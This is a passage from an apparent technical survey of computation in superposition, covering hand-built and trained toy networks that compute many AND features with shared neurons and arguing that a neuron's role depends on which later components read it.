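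They support the objection by counting bits. The layer can be described by listing the features each neuron connects to, or by listing the neurons that serve each pair of features. With m input features and m neurons, the first list takes about m^(3/2) bits and the second about m² bits, ignoring logarithms. A shorter description is usually better, so this favors describing the layer by neuron.

In the example with 1,000 features, specifying each neuron's 50 features takes about 282 bits, so the list for all 10,000 neurons takes about 2.8 million bits. Specifying the 25 neurons for each pair of features takes about 248 bits, so the list for all 499,500 pairs takes about 124 million bits, which is 44 times as long.

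The larger number overstates how many bits are needed, as Vaintrob and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. The neurons that serve "A and B" are those that connect to both A and B, so the 2.8 million bits determine all 499,500 groups. A description in terms of pairs can therefore consist of the incoming weights and one sentence on how to find the neurons for a pair. Vaintrob and colleagues nevertheless consider it natural to forget this structure when thinking in terms of pairs.

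A more serious gap, which their count doesn't address, is that neither list includes which pairs the later parts of the network read. Those parts may read every pair, a thousand of them, or none, and specifying which ones can take up to one more bit per pair, or 499,500 bits in the example. The incoming weights need not contain any of this information, since the same layer works whichever pairs are read. The description by neuron is therefore a complete account of how the layer responds to its inputs, but not of what the network computes with the layer.

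Once we know the readers, the account by pair can also become shorter than the account by neuron. For example, a reader might average the 25 neurons for "A and B". The account by neuron describes its input as the average of 25 counts, which together involve A, B and about 720 of the other 998 features. This is exact but very long. The account by pair describes the same input as "A and B" plus a small error. It takes about 19 bits, enough to pick one pair out of 499,500, and is accurate enough for any reader that tolerates the error.

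Vaintrob and colleagues accept the objection in some cases. The features that feed each neuron might form a natural family, so that the presence of any two members is worth detecting in itself. Later computation might also treat the neurons that way. For instance, the output might add up all the neurons, because two members of any one family are enough to show that an image contains a dog. They say it would then be silly to describe the output as a combination of ANDs. They think it is right to describe the neurons by pairs of features when the families don't look natural, or when later components can reasonably be seen as taking those pairs as inputs. If superposition is common, they expect such cases to be common too.

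Of these two tests, the one about later components seems to matter more. Let A, B and C be wheels, windows and headlights, which form a natural family. If a single later component uses N alone to detect cars, N's role is "at least two car parts". If later components instead extract "wheels and windows" and "windows and headlights" separately, perhaps to tell a side view from a front view, N's role is to help compute each of those ANDs, even though the family is just as natural. Conversely, a neuron could connect to three unrelated features and be read by a single later component that uses nothing else. Its role would then be "at least two of these three", even if that seemed arbitrary. Whether a family looks natural may be a useful hint about what later parts of the network read, but we still have to check what they read.

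### Computed for which component?

The same discussion led Vaintrob and colleagues to question whether a feature is ever simply "computed". If x and y are inputs, a single ReLU(x + y − 1) recovers "x and y", so one could say that the AND was present before the layer, just not in a linear form. With a more powerful way of reading, even more features would count as present. If the reading device were as large as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, anything that GPT-3 makes available in its last layer would already count as computed in the prompt. The input always contains the information, because every feature a network computes is a function of its input.

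One proposal is to describe a feature as "computed for" a particular component when it is in a form that this kind of component can use as an input. The features computed for a language model's neurons may differ from those computed for its attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another.

Attention heads illustrate the difference. A head scores pairs of positions, and the score determines how much information moves between them. To calculate the score, the head multiplies linear readings of one position by linear readings of the other. Suppose A is readable at the current word and B at an earlier word. The product of the two readings is 1 if both features are present and 0 otherwise, so the head computes this AND without any neurons. But the head takes only weighted sums within each position, so for it to attend to earlier words that have both B and C, a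 layer of neurons has to compute "B and C" at those words first.

Components also differ in how much error they tolerate. Adding up many ANDs requires each one to be more accurate than rounding a single AND does. So a layer can compute an AND accurately enough for one component that reads it but not for another.

This suggestion fits the argument about N, except that "computed for a component" refers to what a component could read from the layer, while a neuron's role, as defined here, depends on what later components do read. Hänni and colleagues warn that a network may leave many readable features unused, so a list of everything computed for the attention heads would still not be a list of roles.

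### Where the claim stops

N fires when at least two of A, B and C are present, and this fully describes when it fires, whatever the readers do. For some purposes, such as predicting which inputs will activate the neuron, that is all we need. But it doesn't specify what the neuron's activity contributes to.

Some neurons have the role that their firing condition suggests. This is true of a neuron whose inputs form one natural family and whose output is read by a single downstream computation, without being combined with other neurons. It is also true of a neuron that computes ReLU(A + B − 1) in a layer with one neuron per pair of features, provided that something reads it. How many neurons in language models are this simple is an empirical question.

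If we know that later parts of the network read all the pairs, we don't need a separate list of readouts for every neuron to explain its role. Each neuron then contributes equally to the AND of every pair among its features, and we can identify those pairs from its incoming weights. The difficulty arises when later parts of the network read only some of the pairs.

A neuron's incoming weights can also be evidence about its readers, even though they don't determine them. During training, the signal that adjusts the incoming weights passes backward through the outgoing weights, so what later parts of the network read from the neuron influences what it comes to respond to. The argument about N compares networks that someone could build, but it doesn't show that training would produce the same incoming weights for N under all three sets of readers.

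The targeted construction, which computes only a chosen list of pairs, shows how strong this evidence can be. In the earlier example, with 10,000 neurons, 100,000 features and 100,000 chosen pairs, a single neuron reveals little because only about 1 in 500 pairs of its features is on the list.

Anyone with all the neurons' incoming weights could recover the list of chosen pairs by counting how many neurons any two features share, without looking at any reader. Each feature belongs to two chosen pairs on average and so connects to about 50 neurons. Two features that form a chosen pair share at least 25 neurons, while any other two share only about 0.25 on average, by chance.

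The incoming weights of a whole layer may therefore contain information about which pairs the network reads, even if the weights of one neuron don't. They do in the targeted layer because its construction assigns extra neurons to the chosen pairs. In the universal AND layer, every pair shares about 25 neurons, so we can't tell from the count which pairs the network reads. Even in the targeted layer, if a later part of the network used only half of the chosen pairs and the other half kept their neurons, the incoming weights would not change.

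## How much information does it take to say which features a layer computes?

Specifying which features a layer computes takes information, and the network's weights have to contain that information. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* uses this fact to derive an upper limit on how many features a network of a given size can compute.

### Counting the possible lists

Suppose one architecture can compute any list of m′ pairwise ANDs and output them in the list's order, given the right weights. Different lists need different weights, since a network with the same weights gives the same outputs. The weights must therefore have at least as many possible settings as there are lists. Even a single set of m′ ANDs has m′! orders, and log₂(m′!) is roughly m′ log₂ m′, so the weights need on the order of m′ log m′ bits.

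The example of the targeted construction had 100,000 chosen pairs among 100,000 features. These features form about 5 billion possible pairs, so naming one pair takes about 32 bits, and naming all 100,000 chosen pairs in order takes about 3.2 million bits.

A layer of d neurons that takes input from another layer of d neurons has d² weights. With a fixed number of layers and bits per weight, d² must be at least of order m′ log m′, so d must be at least of order √(m′ log m′). In the example, a single square matrix with one bit per weight would need at least 1,800 neurons, and one with eight bits per weight would need about 630. d neurons can therefore compute at most on the order of d²/log d features.

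The bound still holds if the network makes mistakes on some inputs, but the choice of test inputs matters. On most inputs nearly every AND is false, so a network that always outputs zeros would almost always be right. Adler and Shavit therefore test only inputs that make exactly one of the m′ ANDs true. They also keep only orders of the list that differ from one another on many test inputs, so that the network's outputs still match the correct order better than any other, as in an error-correcting code. In the example, the order alone takes about 1.5 million bits, or about 1.2 million if the network can be wrong on 10% of the test inputs.

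Storing features takes far less width than computing them. A layer can store m′ sparse features in on the order of log m′ dimensions, so the number it can store grows exponentially with its width d. Specifying the m′ directions also takes a long list, but that list is in the weights that write and read them, which a count of dimensions doesn't include. When one layer of d neurons feeds another and the features stay in superposition throughout, the list of ANDs to compute can only be stored in the d² weights between the layers.

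### One function, or all pairs at once

The theorem covers almost all lists in the family. One exception is "x₁ and x₂, x₂ and x₃, x₃ and x₄" and so on, which takes one sentence to describe however long it gets. A trained network computes one particular function, which could be an exception, so the theorem gives no minimum for the information in its weights.

Adler and Shavit suggest, without proof, that the argument might still apply to the architecture of a language model before training. If training on differently shuffled versions of the same text always gave sufficiently different functions, an architecture trained on r words would need on the order of r log r bits.

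Much of the bound also comes from the order of the outputs. If m features form N pairs and only the set of m′ ANDs matters, the minimum without errors is about m′ log₂(N/m′) bits. This is zero when m′ = N, because there is only one way to choose all N pairs.

Universal AND is this case. When each feature has its own input coordinate, the layer's width grows only as a power of log m, far below √(m′ log m′), but this doesn't contradict the bound. In the example with 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons, specifying an arbitrary order for all 499,500 ANDs takes about 8.7 million bits, and the layer's incoming weights contain only 2.8 million bits. The readout vectors supply the rest. They form a matrix with 499,500 rows and 10,000 columns, and swapping two rows swaps two outputs without changing the layer. The minimum number of bits still holds, but it can't be converted into a minimum number of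 neurons here, because that step requires every weight matrix to have d rows and d columns.

### Routing features by how many outputs they affect

Adler and Shavit also describe a network that nearly reaches their limit. It computes any list of m′ ANDs using a constant number of layers, with on the order of √m′ log m′ neurons in each. It makes no errors when at most two features are present. The builder draws the connections at random, tests every pair, and draws again if any answer is wrong. Allowing up to s features to be present multiplies the width by about s2ˢ log m. When s is 10, the factor s2ˢ is about 10,000.

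The best way to connect a feature depends on its influence, which is the number of outputs that can change when the feature changes. For a list of ANDs, a feature's influence is the number of listed pairs that contain it. Adler and Shavit call a feature light if it appears in at most m′^(1/4) pairs, where m′ is the total number of listed pairs, and heavy otherwise. With a million pairs, the boundary is about 32.

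| Features in the pair | How the network computes their AND |
|---|---|
| both light | The pair gets its own random set of neurons, and both features connect to all of them. |
| both heavy | Each feature gets random neurons regardless of its pairs, and the readout averages the neurons they share. |
| one heavy, one light | The heavy feature gets random neurons, and the light one connects to some of the neurons of its heavy partners. |

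The set of neurons for a pair of light features is an output channel, and it works like the set for a listed pair in the targeted construction. Adler and colleagues later found similar channels in small trained networks.

The boundary at m′^(1/4) follows from how often channels collide. Each channel contains about log m′ neurons, so a feature in k pairs connects to about k log m′ of the layer's √m′ log m′ neurons. If two present features don't form a listed pair, they still share about

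(k log m′)² / (√m′ log m′) = (k²/√m′) log m′

neurons by chance. Up to k = m′^(1/4), this is no more than the size of one channel. Above that, the false activity outgrows the signal. Heavy features can use the universal AND method instead because there are few of them. Each appears in more than m′^(1/4) pairs, so there are fewer than 2m′^(3/4) heavy features.

One part of the network handles pairs that combine a light feature with a heavy one, meaning a feature in more than √m′ pairs. It connects each heavy feature to a constant fraction of its neurons, so two heavy features together would wrongly switch on neurons throughout this part. To prevent this, Adler and Shavit add one neuron that fires when at least two heavy features are present. Its large negative outgoing weights set all the outputs of this part to zero, while another part computes the AND of the two heavy features.

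This neuron's role can be seen only from its outgoing weights. Its inputs make it look like a detector for a combination of very common features, but nothing downstream uses it to check for that combination. Its role is to prevent false answers about other pairs.

In the targeted example, counting the neurons that two features share recovers the whole list. Here, this method works for pairs of light features but not for pairs of heavy ones, because two heavy features share about log m′ neurons whether or not their pair is on the list.

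### Keeping errors small through many layers

Adler and Shavit's network rounds each stored value to 0 or 1, so its outputs are exact and any number of copies can be run in sequence. Hänni and colleagues instead rely on correction layers, which alternate with their AND layers.

A correction layer computes no new features. It reads all m features approximately and writes each one to its own random set of about √(d/s) neurons, with random signs. Before the rounding step, a neuron's value includes small errors from all the features connected to it, of which there are about m/√(sd). If each reading is off by about ε, the random signs make the errors partly cancel, and their total is about

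ε√(m/√(sd)).

With 10,000 neurons, three features present and an ε of 0.01, the total error is about 0.11 for 20,000 features, which is small enough for rounding to remove. For a million features it is about 0.76, which is above the limit of 1/3. If ε is about 1/√d, as it is for random directions, the total error stays below 1 only while the number of features, m, is below about d^(3/2). The same limit applies to universal AND on features in superposition.

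After a successful correction, the remaining error comes from overlaps between the new random sets. It is of order √(s/d), up to logarithms, whatever the error was before, so errors don't accumulate over a long chain of layers. Hänni and colleagues suggest that the true limit on how many features a network can store and compute with is about d² rather than d^(3/2). Shi and colleagues caution that this is an informal estimate, not a theorem.

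Neurons in a correction layer respond to features that the previous layer already represented. Someone who studied only when these neurons fire would see the same features and could easily miss that the layer's role is to remove errors. A network with such layers should also tolerate small disturbances. Hänni and colleagues cite an earlier finding that small changes to the activations of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, often barely change its output. They consider this only weak evidence of error correction.

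### From single ANDs to small networks

A real network may need several steps to compute a feature, not just one AND. In *Circuits in Superposition*, Bushnaq and Mendel of the AI safety organization Apollo Research therefore pack whole small networks, or circuits, into a larger one. Only a few circuits receive an input at the same time. Each neuron of a circuit corresponds to several neurons in the large network, and the next layer averages their outputs, much as a readout for "A and B" does.

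Bushnaq and Mendel conclude that the number of circuits a large network can hold depends on the circuits' total number of parameters, not neurons. This is because specifying each circuit takes some minimum number of bits, and the network's weights must contain enough bits for all of them.

However, their calculation for networks with several layers underestimated how errors grow. *Circuits in Superposition 2*, a 2025 sequel by Linda Linsefors and Lucius Bushnaq, corrects it. Active circuits leak some activity into the neurons of inactive ones. An inactive circuit has no input, but its weights are still there, so the next layer can return the leaked activity to the active circuits as noise. This noise first appears in the second layer, so it doesn't occur in experiments on networks with a single computing layer.

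The sequel controls the noise by assuming that inactive circuits ignore small disturbances. It also lets neurons from two different circuits share at most one neuron of the large network, and it changes which circuits share neurons from layer to layer. If each circuit has w neurons per layer and s circuits are active, the large network can then hold up to about

d²/(s²w²)

circuits, ignoring logarithms. A circuit has w² weights per layer, so all the circuits together have at most about d²/s² weights per layer, compared with d² in the large network.

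A network with 10,000 neurons per layer and ten neurons per circuit could hold 1,000 circuits if they shared no neurons. If it instead holds 10,000 circuits, three of them active, the sequel's estimate of the typical error, √(sTw²/d²), is about 0.17 times the signal, ignoring constant factors. Here s is the number of active circuits, T the total number of circuits, w the number of neurons per circuit and d the number per layer. If each circuit neuron uses six neurons of the large network, each neuron of the large network is used by about 60 circuit neurons. *Rotations in Superposition*, a follow-up with a hand-built network, uses six pairs of neurons to indicate whether a circuit is on. With more than six pairs, its method of allocating neurons would make some circuits share more than one neuron.

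In these constructions, the weight between two neurons is the sum of contributions from all the circuits that use both neurons. Bushnaq and Mendel hope that if real networks are built in a similar way, researchers could explain them by splitting the full set of weights into one part per circuit, without assigning a purpose to each neuron.

### Why errors come together

The limits so far concern the neurons and weights that do the computing. In *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) instead ask how wide a stored vector must be for later units to read the AND of every pair from it. Each pair has its own reading unit, so d here is only the width of that vector.

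The vector is the sum of random directions for the s features present, chosen at random from all m. To decide whether A and B are both present, a unit adds the readings for A and B and checks whether the total exceeds a threshold. The total should be 2 if they are and at most 1 otherwise, so the obvious threshold is 1.5.

Two natural accuracy requirements are that the average number of wrong answers per input goes to zero as m grows, or that the chance of every answer being right goes to one. The widths they need differ by a factor of two. The table gives both widths for large m when log s is much smaller than log m, using natural logarithms.

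| Requirement | Threshold of 1.5 | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The average number of errors goes to zero | 16 s log m | 4 s log m |
| The chance of no error at all goes to one | 8 s log m | 2 s log m |

To see where 16 and 8 come from, consider the pairs with one present and one absent feature, whose totals should be 1. Each single reading has a random error with a standard deviation of about √(s/d), so the error in a sum of two readings is √2 times as large. If the pairs were independent, the largest error among them would be about √(2 log m) standard deviations, because there are about sm pairs and log s is small. It stays below 1/2 if

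√2 × √(2 log m) × √(s/d) < 1/2,

which means d > 16 s log m.

But the pairs aren't independent, because all their totals come from only s readings of present features and m − s readings of absent ones. The worst total is the largest reading of a present feature plus the largest reading of an absent one. When s is small, the error in the absent feature's reading dominates, so the condition is only √(2 log m) × √(s/d) < 1/2, or d > 8 s log m.

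Keeping the average number of errors low requires more width because many errors can occur on the same input. If A is present and its reading happens to be unusually high, the total rises for every pair of A with an absent feature, and a huge number of those pairs can fail at once. Such inputs are rare, but each can contribute so many errors that they dominate the average. Li and colleagues simulated an extreme case with 1,024 features present out of 1,024⁶⁴. All 4,096 simulated inputs gave only correct answers, although the expected number of errors per input was about 2.8 × 10¹⁹.

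Raising the threshold above 1.5 helps because far fewer pairs have both features present than have only one. The pairs with both need little safety margin, so almost the whole gap between 1 and 2 can serve as the margin for pairs with only one. Doubling that margin reduces the required width to a quarter.

The differences are smaller at more realistic sizes. For a million features with 20 present, the full formulas give widths of about 5,400 and 4,700 with a threshold of 1.5, and about 3,400 and 3,200 with the best threshold. These thresholds assume that the present features are chosen at random. If the answers must be right for every possible selection, as the strict definition of readability requires, the width with a threshold of 1.5 grows as s² log m instead.

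A wrong answer about "A and B" may therefore come from a reading that many other units share. Studying that one pair would not show how many other pairs fail with it.

### A limit on a layer is not a limit on a neuron

In the targeted example, the list of 100,000 pairs takes 3.2 million bits, or an average of 320 bits for each of the 10,000 neurons. But explaining a single neuron takes about 8,000 bits, because the explanation must name the roughly 250 pairs that the neuron helps compute. Explaining every neuron separately would take 80 million bits, 25 times as many as the list, because each pair would appear in the explanations of all 25 of its neurons.

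An individual neuron can also be much simpler than the average suggests. One sentence is enough to explain the neuron that turns off part of Adler and Shavit's network, even though the network may compute a list that takes millions of bits to write down. A lower bound for the layer therefore doesn't show that any particular neuron is hard to explain.

It does show that the list has to be somewhere in the weights, and in the targeted layer researchers can recover it only by looking at the weights of many neurons together. The shortest explanation of such a layer gives the list and the rule that assigns neurons to pairs once, then derives each neuron's role from them. In a trained network, researchers would have to discover both the list and the rule.

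## Do trained networks share neurons in this way?

In the constructions described so far, a person chose the weights. Training instead adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce a loss, a number that measures the network's errors, and may arrive at a different solution. Researchers have checked this in networks small enough to analyze in detail. Several of these networks do share neurons, but whether and how they do so depends on the loss and the task.

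### Neurons that cancel each other's errors

The oldest example is a 2022 network by Elhage and colleagues that uses 40 neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features. They traced how several neurons together produce one output. Shi and colleagues describe some of its neurons as removing the side effects of others.

As a made-up example, suppose a neuron receives x with a weight of 2 and y with a weight of 1/2, and feeds the output for |x| with a weight of 1/2 and the output for |y| with a weight of 2. If only x is present and equals 1, the neuron outputs 2, which adds the correct 1 to the output for |x| but an unwanted 4 to the output for |y|. If only y is present and equals 1, the neuron adds the correct 1 to the output for |y| and an unwanted 0.25 to the output for |x|. Most of the interference therefore goes from x to the output for |y|, and a second neuron that fires on x can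 remove it with a weight of −4 on that output. A more negative weight also works, because a ReLU at the output turns negative totals into zero.

The second neuron fires only when x is positive, so it looks like a detector for x. Its weight on |y| makes sense only if we know that the first neuron raises |y| at the same time. So to explain the second neuron, we need both neurons' outgoing weights.

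This network is weak evidence about computation, though. Newgas considers the computation in such models largely trivial in *Compressed Computation*. The layer is also narrower than its input, so it is hard to tell whether the network shares neurons because it has too little room to store the features or too few nonlinear units to compute with.

### A hundred functions from fifty neurons

Braun and colleagues set a similar task in 2025. Each of 100 features is usually 0 and otherwise takes a random value between −1 and 1. The network has to output the ReLU of every feature, using 50 neurons. Without sharing neurons, it could compute 50 of these functions exactly and ignore the other 50. An ignored feature produces an average squared error of 1/6 when it is present, so ignoring half of the features gives an average of 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network's error was lower, which suggested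 that it was computing more functions than it had neurons.

The design had two further parts. A fixed random matrix first spread the 100 features over 1,000 dimensions, and a residual connection added the layer's input to its output. The 100 random directions are not exactly perpendicular, so the residual connection returned each feature with small amounts of the other 99, which the neurons then had to correct. Bhagat and colleagues show that this is equivalent to training a plain layer of 50 neurons to output

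ReLU(x) + Mx,

where x is the list of features and the matrix M mixes them slightly.

When they removed M, the advantage disappeared. They also took a network trained with M and continued training it without M. Its loss immediately returned to that of the simple solution, so the mixing had not merely helped training find a good way to compute the ReLUs. The advantage grew with the typical size of M's entries up to about 0.03 and shrank beyond that. Random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically overlap by about the same amount. The neurons mostly read and wrote along the 50 directions in which M is strongest.

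Bhagat and colleagues could not fully explain the trained network's solution. Weights they derived from M alone beat the simple solution but did not beat the trained network. Shi and colleagues add that the curves come from single runs without error bars. Still, the advantage clearly depended on the mixing.

Someone who looked only at the neurons could easily have missed this. Each feature drew on several neurons, which together supplied about 70% of its correct output, and performance was similar across features. The neurons did share features, but the benefit came from fitting Mx, which is not one of the 100 functions. To explain a neuron here, researchers first had to work out what the target contained, including a part nobody had intended.

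### Why the loss matters

Geometry explains why sharing brought no advantage without the mixing. Suppose one feature is present at a time, with a value of 1. The correct output is a list of 100 numbers, with a 1 in that feature's place and zeros elsewhere, so the 100 possible correct outputs are perpendicular vectors of length 1. The network's outputs are weighted sums of 50 patterns, one per neuron, so they lie in a subspace of at most 50 dimensions.

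The squared distances from 100 perpendicular arrows of length 1 to a 50-dimensional subspace add up to 50, whatever the subspace's orientation. The squared error therefore averages at least 1/2 per feature. Computing half of the functions exactly and ignoring the rest achieves this minimum, so sharing neurons can at best match it. These neurons have no biases, so the same argument holds for any positive value, and averaging over the possible values gives the 0.083 from before.

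A loss that uses the fourth power of the error changes the comparison because it penalizes a few large errors much more than many small ones. A bound in Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, limits how small the interference can get. If each feature's own reading has full strength, the average squared interference for m features and d neurons is at least (m − d)/(d(m − 1)), which is 1/99 for 100 features and 50 neurons. The table assumes that the interference reaches this minimum and affects all 99 other outputs equally.

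| Solution | Squared errors, total per feature | Fourth powers, total per feature |
|---|---|---|
| half the features exact, half ignored | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| all features shared, outputs at half strength | 0.50 | 0.063 |
| all features shared, outputs at 0.8 of full strength | 0.68 | 0.006 |

Sharing is better by a factor of almost 90 with the fourth power of the error, but with squared error it is no better than ignoring half of the features, and the version with stronger outputs is worse.

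### A code for each feature

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried this change of loss. They removed the residual connection, so that the target was exactly ReLU(x), and made each feature present on 2% of inputs, or about two features at a time. With squared error, the network computed only half of the 100 functions. With the error raised to the fourth power, it computed all of them about equally well. The features' errors varied by 3% around their mean, compared with about 100% for squared error. Every other exponent they tried between 2.5 and 8 also spread the errors evenly.

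In the network trained on the fourth power, the incoming weights fall into two clearly separate groups, around 0.34 and around −0.02. A feature's code is the set of neurons that it switches on through the large weights. A code contains 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons, and each neuron belongs to the codes of 10 to 12 features.

The readout vectors are almost proportional to the pseudoinverse of the incoming weights, the matrix that comes closest to undoing them. Because the codes overlap little, each output depends mostly on the neurons in its own feature's code. Replacing the trained readouts with a scaled pseudoinverse raised the loss by only 15%.

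The researchers also tested the codes by taking the activations that one feature produced on its code and moving them onto the neurons of another feature's code. For every pair of features with codes of the same length, the second feature's output was then the largest. So the output depends much more on which neurons are active than on exactly how active they are.

A description with only three numbers reproduces most of the network's performance. The numbers are the weight for neurons in a feature's code, the weight for all other neurons, and a scale for the readouts.

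| Network | Loss relative to the trained network |
|---|---|
| trained codes, three numbers | 1.13 |
| best designed codes, three numbers | 1.12 |
| half the features exact, a constant added to the other outputs | about 26 |
| half the features exact, the others ignored | about 28 |
| random network | about 56 |

The best designed codes were random, except that every code had the same length and every neuron belonged to the same number of codes. The researchers then swapped connections to reduce the overlaps between codes. These codes do as well as the trained ones, so which features share a neuron seems to matter little. We therefore shouldn't expect a neuron's 11 or so features to have anything in common.

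When a single feature is present, the network outputs only about 0.81 of the correct value, which reduces the interference on the many absent features. In the idealized calculation above, a strength of 0.82 minimizes the total of the fourth powers, so the weak outputs are roughly what this loss should produce. Shi and colleagues point out that the network doesn't establish the universal AND theorem's guarantee of a limit on the error for every allowed input.

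A neuron's large incoming weights show which features it helps to encode. Each output mostly reads the neurons in its own feature's code, so the same weights also show which outputs the neuron helps to compute. The incoming weights are therefore a good guide to the neuron's role in this network, although the researchers had to examine the readouts to establish that. The task also makes the role unusually easy to identify, because each output depends on only one input and there is no need to work out which pairs of inputs the outputs use.

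The loss has a similar effect in networks of other sizes. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also got fairly evenly spread errors with 1,000 features and 500 neurons, though they didn't check whether that network used the same codes. Borobia and colleagues trained 400 networks with up to 400 neurons on one family of tasks. With squared error, the interference under the best linear readout was 19 to 32 times the minimum, and no linear rule could guarantee detection of some feature, even when only one feature was present. With the fourth power of the error, the interference was within 0.02% of the minimum, and in the widest networks the detection guarantee failed only when more than ten features were present.

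Borobia and colleagues found, however, that random directions come about as close to the minimum, so being close to it is not a sign of a clever arrangement. They also measured how many features can be present before detection fails, and on this measure the trained networks' lead over an untrained arrangement shrank from 42% to 18% as the networks got wider. The main effect of the fourth power may be that the network leaves no feature out.

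### A layer that works like a Bloom filter

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim credit Gibson's earlier post, *Neural networks learn Bloom filters* (2026), with the first network to learn computation in superposition through training. Gibson gives the network a mixture of a few tokens (words or pieces of words), each with a random positive weight, from a vocabulary much larger than the network's width. The output should assign equal probability to every token in the mixture, regardless of its weight, and none to the others.

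Gibson's network also learned a code for every token. Gibson compares it to a Bloom filter, a data structure that records which items belong to a set. Each item has a few positions in a row of bits, and adding it to the set switches them all on. An item counts as present if all its positions are on. The filter never misses an item in the set, but it occasionally accepts one that isn't, because other items have switched on all of its positions.

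In the network, the tokens have different weights and their codes overlap, so some positions receive much larger totals than others. The neurons appear to even these out. A residual connection carries each total h past the layer. In Gibson's construction, a neuron fires only on the part of h above a threshold b, and then subtracts that part:

h − ReLU(h − b) = min(h, b).

The trained weights fit this account. Each neuron has positive incoming weights from some tokens and negative outgoing weights to exactly the same tokens, so it activates on those tokens and directly lowers their scores. The residual connection already carries the evidence that they are present, and the neuron keeps heavily weighted or overlapping tokens from counting too much. If we looked only at the inputs that activate the neuron, it would look like a detector for those tokens, and we would expect it to raise their probabilities.

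The network's errors also look like those of a Bloom filter. Occasionally the network gives an extra token about the same probability as the correct ones, because the correct tokens' codes together include every neuron in the extra token's code. If even one of those neurons is missing from the correct tokens' codes, the extra token gets only a small probability.

Gibson's explanation is incomplete because it can't account for how evenly the trained network divides the probability. Gibson also stresses that there is no evidence that language models use Bloom filters.

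### Codes in the signs of the weights

For true-or-false features, Adler and colleagues looked for the output channels that Adler and Shavit had used in their theoretical work. Their first network has 16 inputs, 16 neurons and one output. The inputs form eight pairs, and the output should be 1 if both members of at least one pair are present.

The table of incoming weights looks random at first. Adler and colleagues then put the paired inputs side by side and kept only the neurons with positive outgoing weights. On those neurons, the two inputs in each pair have almost identical weights. For example, the paired inputs x₃ and x₁₁ have positive weights on the same six neurons. Finding this pattern therefore required knowing both the formula and the outgoing weights.

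One of the six, neuron 4, belongs to the codes of four pairs. It responds to x₃ and x₄, which belong to different pairs, much as it responds to x₃ and x₁₁. But x₃ and x₄ have only two such neurons in common, and neuron 3 counteracts those two. It fires when x₃ and x₄ are both present and has a negative weight on the output. Its incoming weights from x₃ and x₁₁ have opposite signs and largely cancel. If we recorded only when neuron 3 fires, we might call it a detector for "x₃ and x₄", an AND that the formula doesn't contain, when its role is to prevent a false answer.

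As in the targeted construction, the incoming weights of the whole layer reveal the formula. For each input, Adler and colleagues looked for the other input with the most similar weights across the neurons, ignoring signs. This recovered almost all of the pairs when the network had trained on enough data to answer new examples correctly.

A network can also learn a formula in an unexpected form. Adler and colleagues trained a network to output "yes" only when at least one member of every pair was present. Most of its neurons detected pairs with both members missing and had negative weights on the output. The network had learned to output "yes" unless both members of some pair were missing.

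### How often the codes appear, and when they run out

To compare the codes with chance, Adler and colleagues trained larger sets of networks on formulas made of ANDs of four features, with 32 inputs and 16, 32 or 64 neurons. They counted a neuron as part of an AND's code if it had positive weights from all four features and a positive weight on the output. With 64 neurons and four ANDs, each AND had about 14 such neurons. If the signs were random and half the neurons had positive weights on the output, each AND would have about 32/16 = 2.

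As the formula grows, the codes run out of room. About half of the neurons have a positive weight on the output, and about half of their incoming weights are positive. Each neuron in a code uses four of those positive weights. Ignoring overlaps between the ANDs, the average number of neurons per code is then at most about

(d/2)(m/2)/(4m′) = dm/(16m′).

With 32 inputs, this is 2d/m′, so it falls to 2 when there are as many ANDs as neurons. Networks of all three sizes started to make errors at about this point. Adler and colleagues saw no sign that the networks had another method to fall back on.

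They acknowledge that these networks don't really achieve computation in superposition, since errors begin as soon as the ANDs outnumber the neurons. Networks trained on ANDs of two features coped with many more ANDs than neurons. These single-output networks also have only one readout vector, which extracts the whole formula rather than any particular AND. They therefore show that neurons share the work on many ANDs, but not that each AND can be read out separately.

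The neurons with negative output weights were essential. In networks with 32 neurons and four ANDs, the positive codes appeared within the first two passes through the training data and then hardly changed. The error was still around 55% at that point, and it disappeared only after the neurons with negative output weights also settled into a pattern. So we could identify every positive code and still not understand how the network gets its answers right.

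### Two outputs reading the same neurons

Adler and colleagues also trained a network with 32 inputs, 32 neurons and two outputs. It is the most direct test here of whether a neuron's role depends on which outputs read it. Each output has its own formula of eight four-feature ANDs, and every input appears once in each formula. The network got both outputs right on 97.3% of test examples.

Adler and colleagues sorted the inputs by the ANDs of the first formula and looked at the neurons with positive weights on the first output. Some neurons showed a clear code, but others seemed to have random weights. Each of these seemingly random neurons had a considerably larger weight on the second output. When they sorted the inputs by the ANDs of the second formula instead, nearly all of these neurons' codes appeared.

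A neuron's incoming weights can look meaningless until we know which output it mainly affects. The outgoing weights divide the neurons into three groups: those that mainly affect the first output, those that mainly affect the second, and 12 that have negative weights on both and help prevent false answers.

But this network supports the claim mostly within individual formulas. Its neurons jointly computed the ANDs in a formula, but most contributed to only one formula. Once we know which output a neuron serves, we can mostly ignore its effect on the other output. With three outputs, accuracy was still 95%, but the groups of neurons serving each output were less distinct. With four outputs, there were as many ANDs as neurons, and the error rate was about one in three.

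### When every neuron serves every output

In all these networks, we can at least try to list the features that a neuron serves, but there is no short list for a neuron in the network that Newgas trained on universal AND. Newgas typically used 100 inputs, 1,000 neurons and exactly three features present at a time, and the outputs are the ANDs of all 4,950 pairs of inputs.

About three quarters of the incoming weights are about 0.1 and the rest are about −0.25, in no visible pattern. A typical neuron therefore has positive weights on 75 features and negative weights on 25. It contributes to all 4,950 outputs, with a readout weight whose sign depends on the pair.

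| Neuron's incoming weights on the pair | Number of pairs | Sign of the readout weight for their AND |
|---|---|---|
| both positive | 2,775 | positive |
| one positive, one negative | 1,875 | negative |
| both negative | 300 | positive |

With a bias of 0.05, this neuron fires when all three present features are among its 75 positive ones, which happens on about 42% of inputs. If any of the other 25 features is present, the neuron's total is zero or less. The simplest description of its firing condition, "none of these 25 features is present", is accurate but doesn't identify any of the ANDs that the outputs extract.

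We also can't explain one output with a few neurons. On average, the readout for a given pair uses about 560 neurons with two positive weights, 375 with mixed weights and 60 with two negative weights, which is essentially the whole layer. We can, however, explain the rule in the table. Once we know that rule and that the outputs read every pair, we can work out everything a neuron contributes from its 100 incoming weights. Without the rule, its 4,950 small contributions would seem unrelated.

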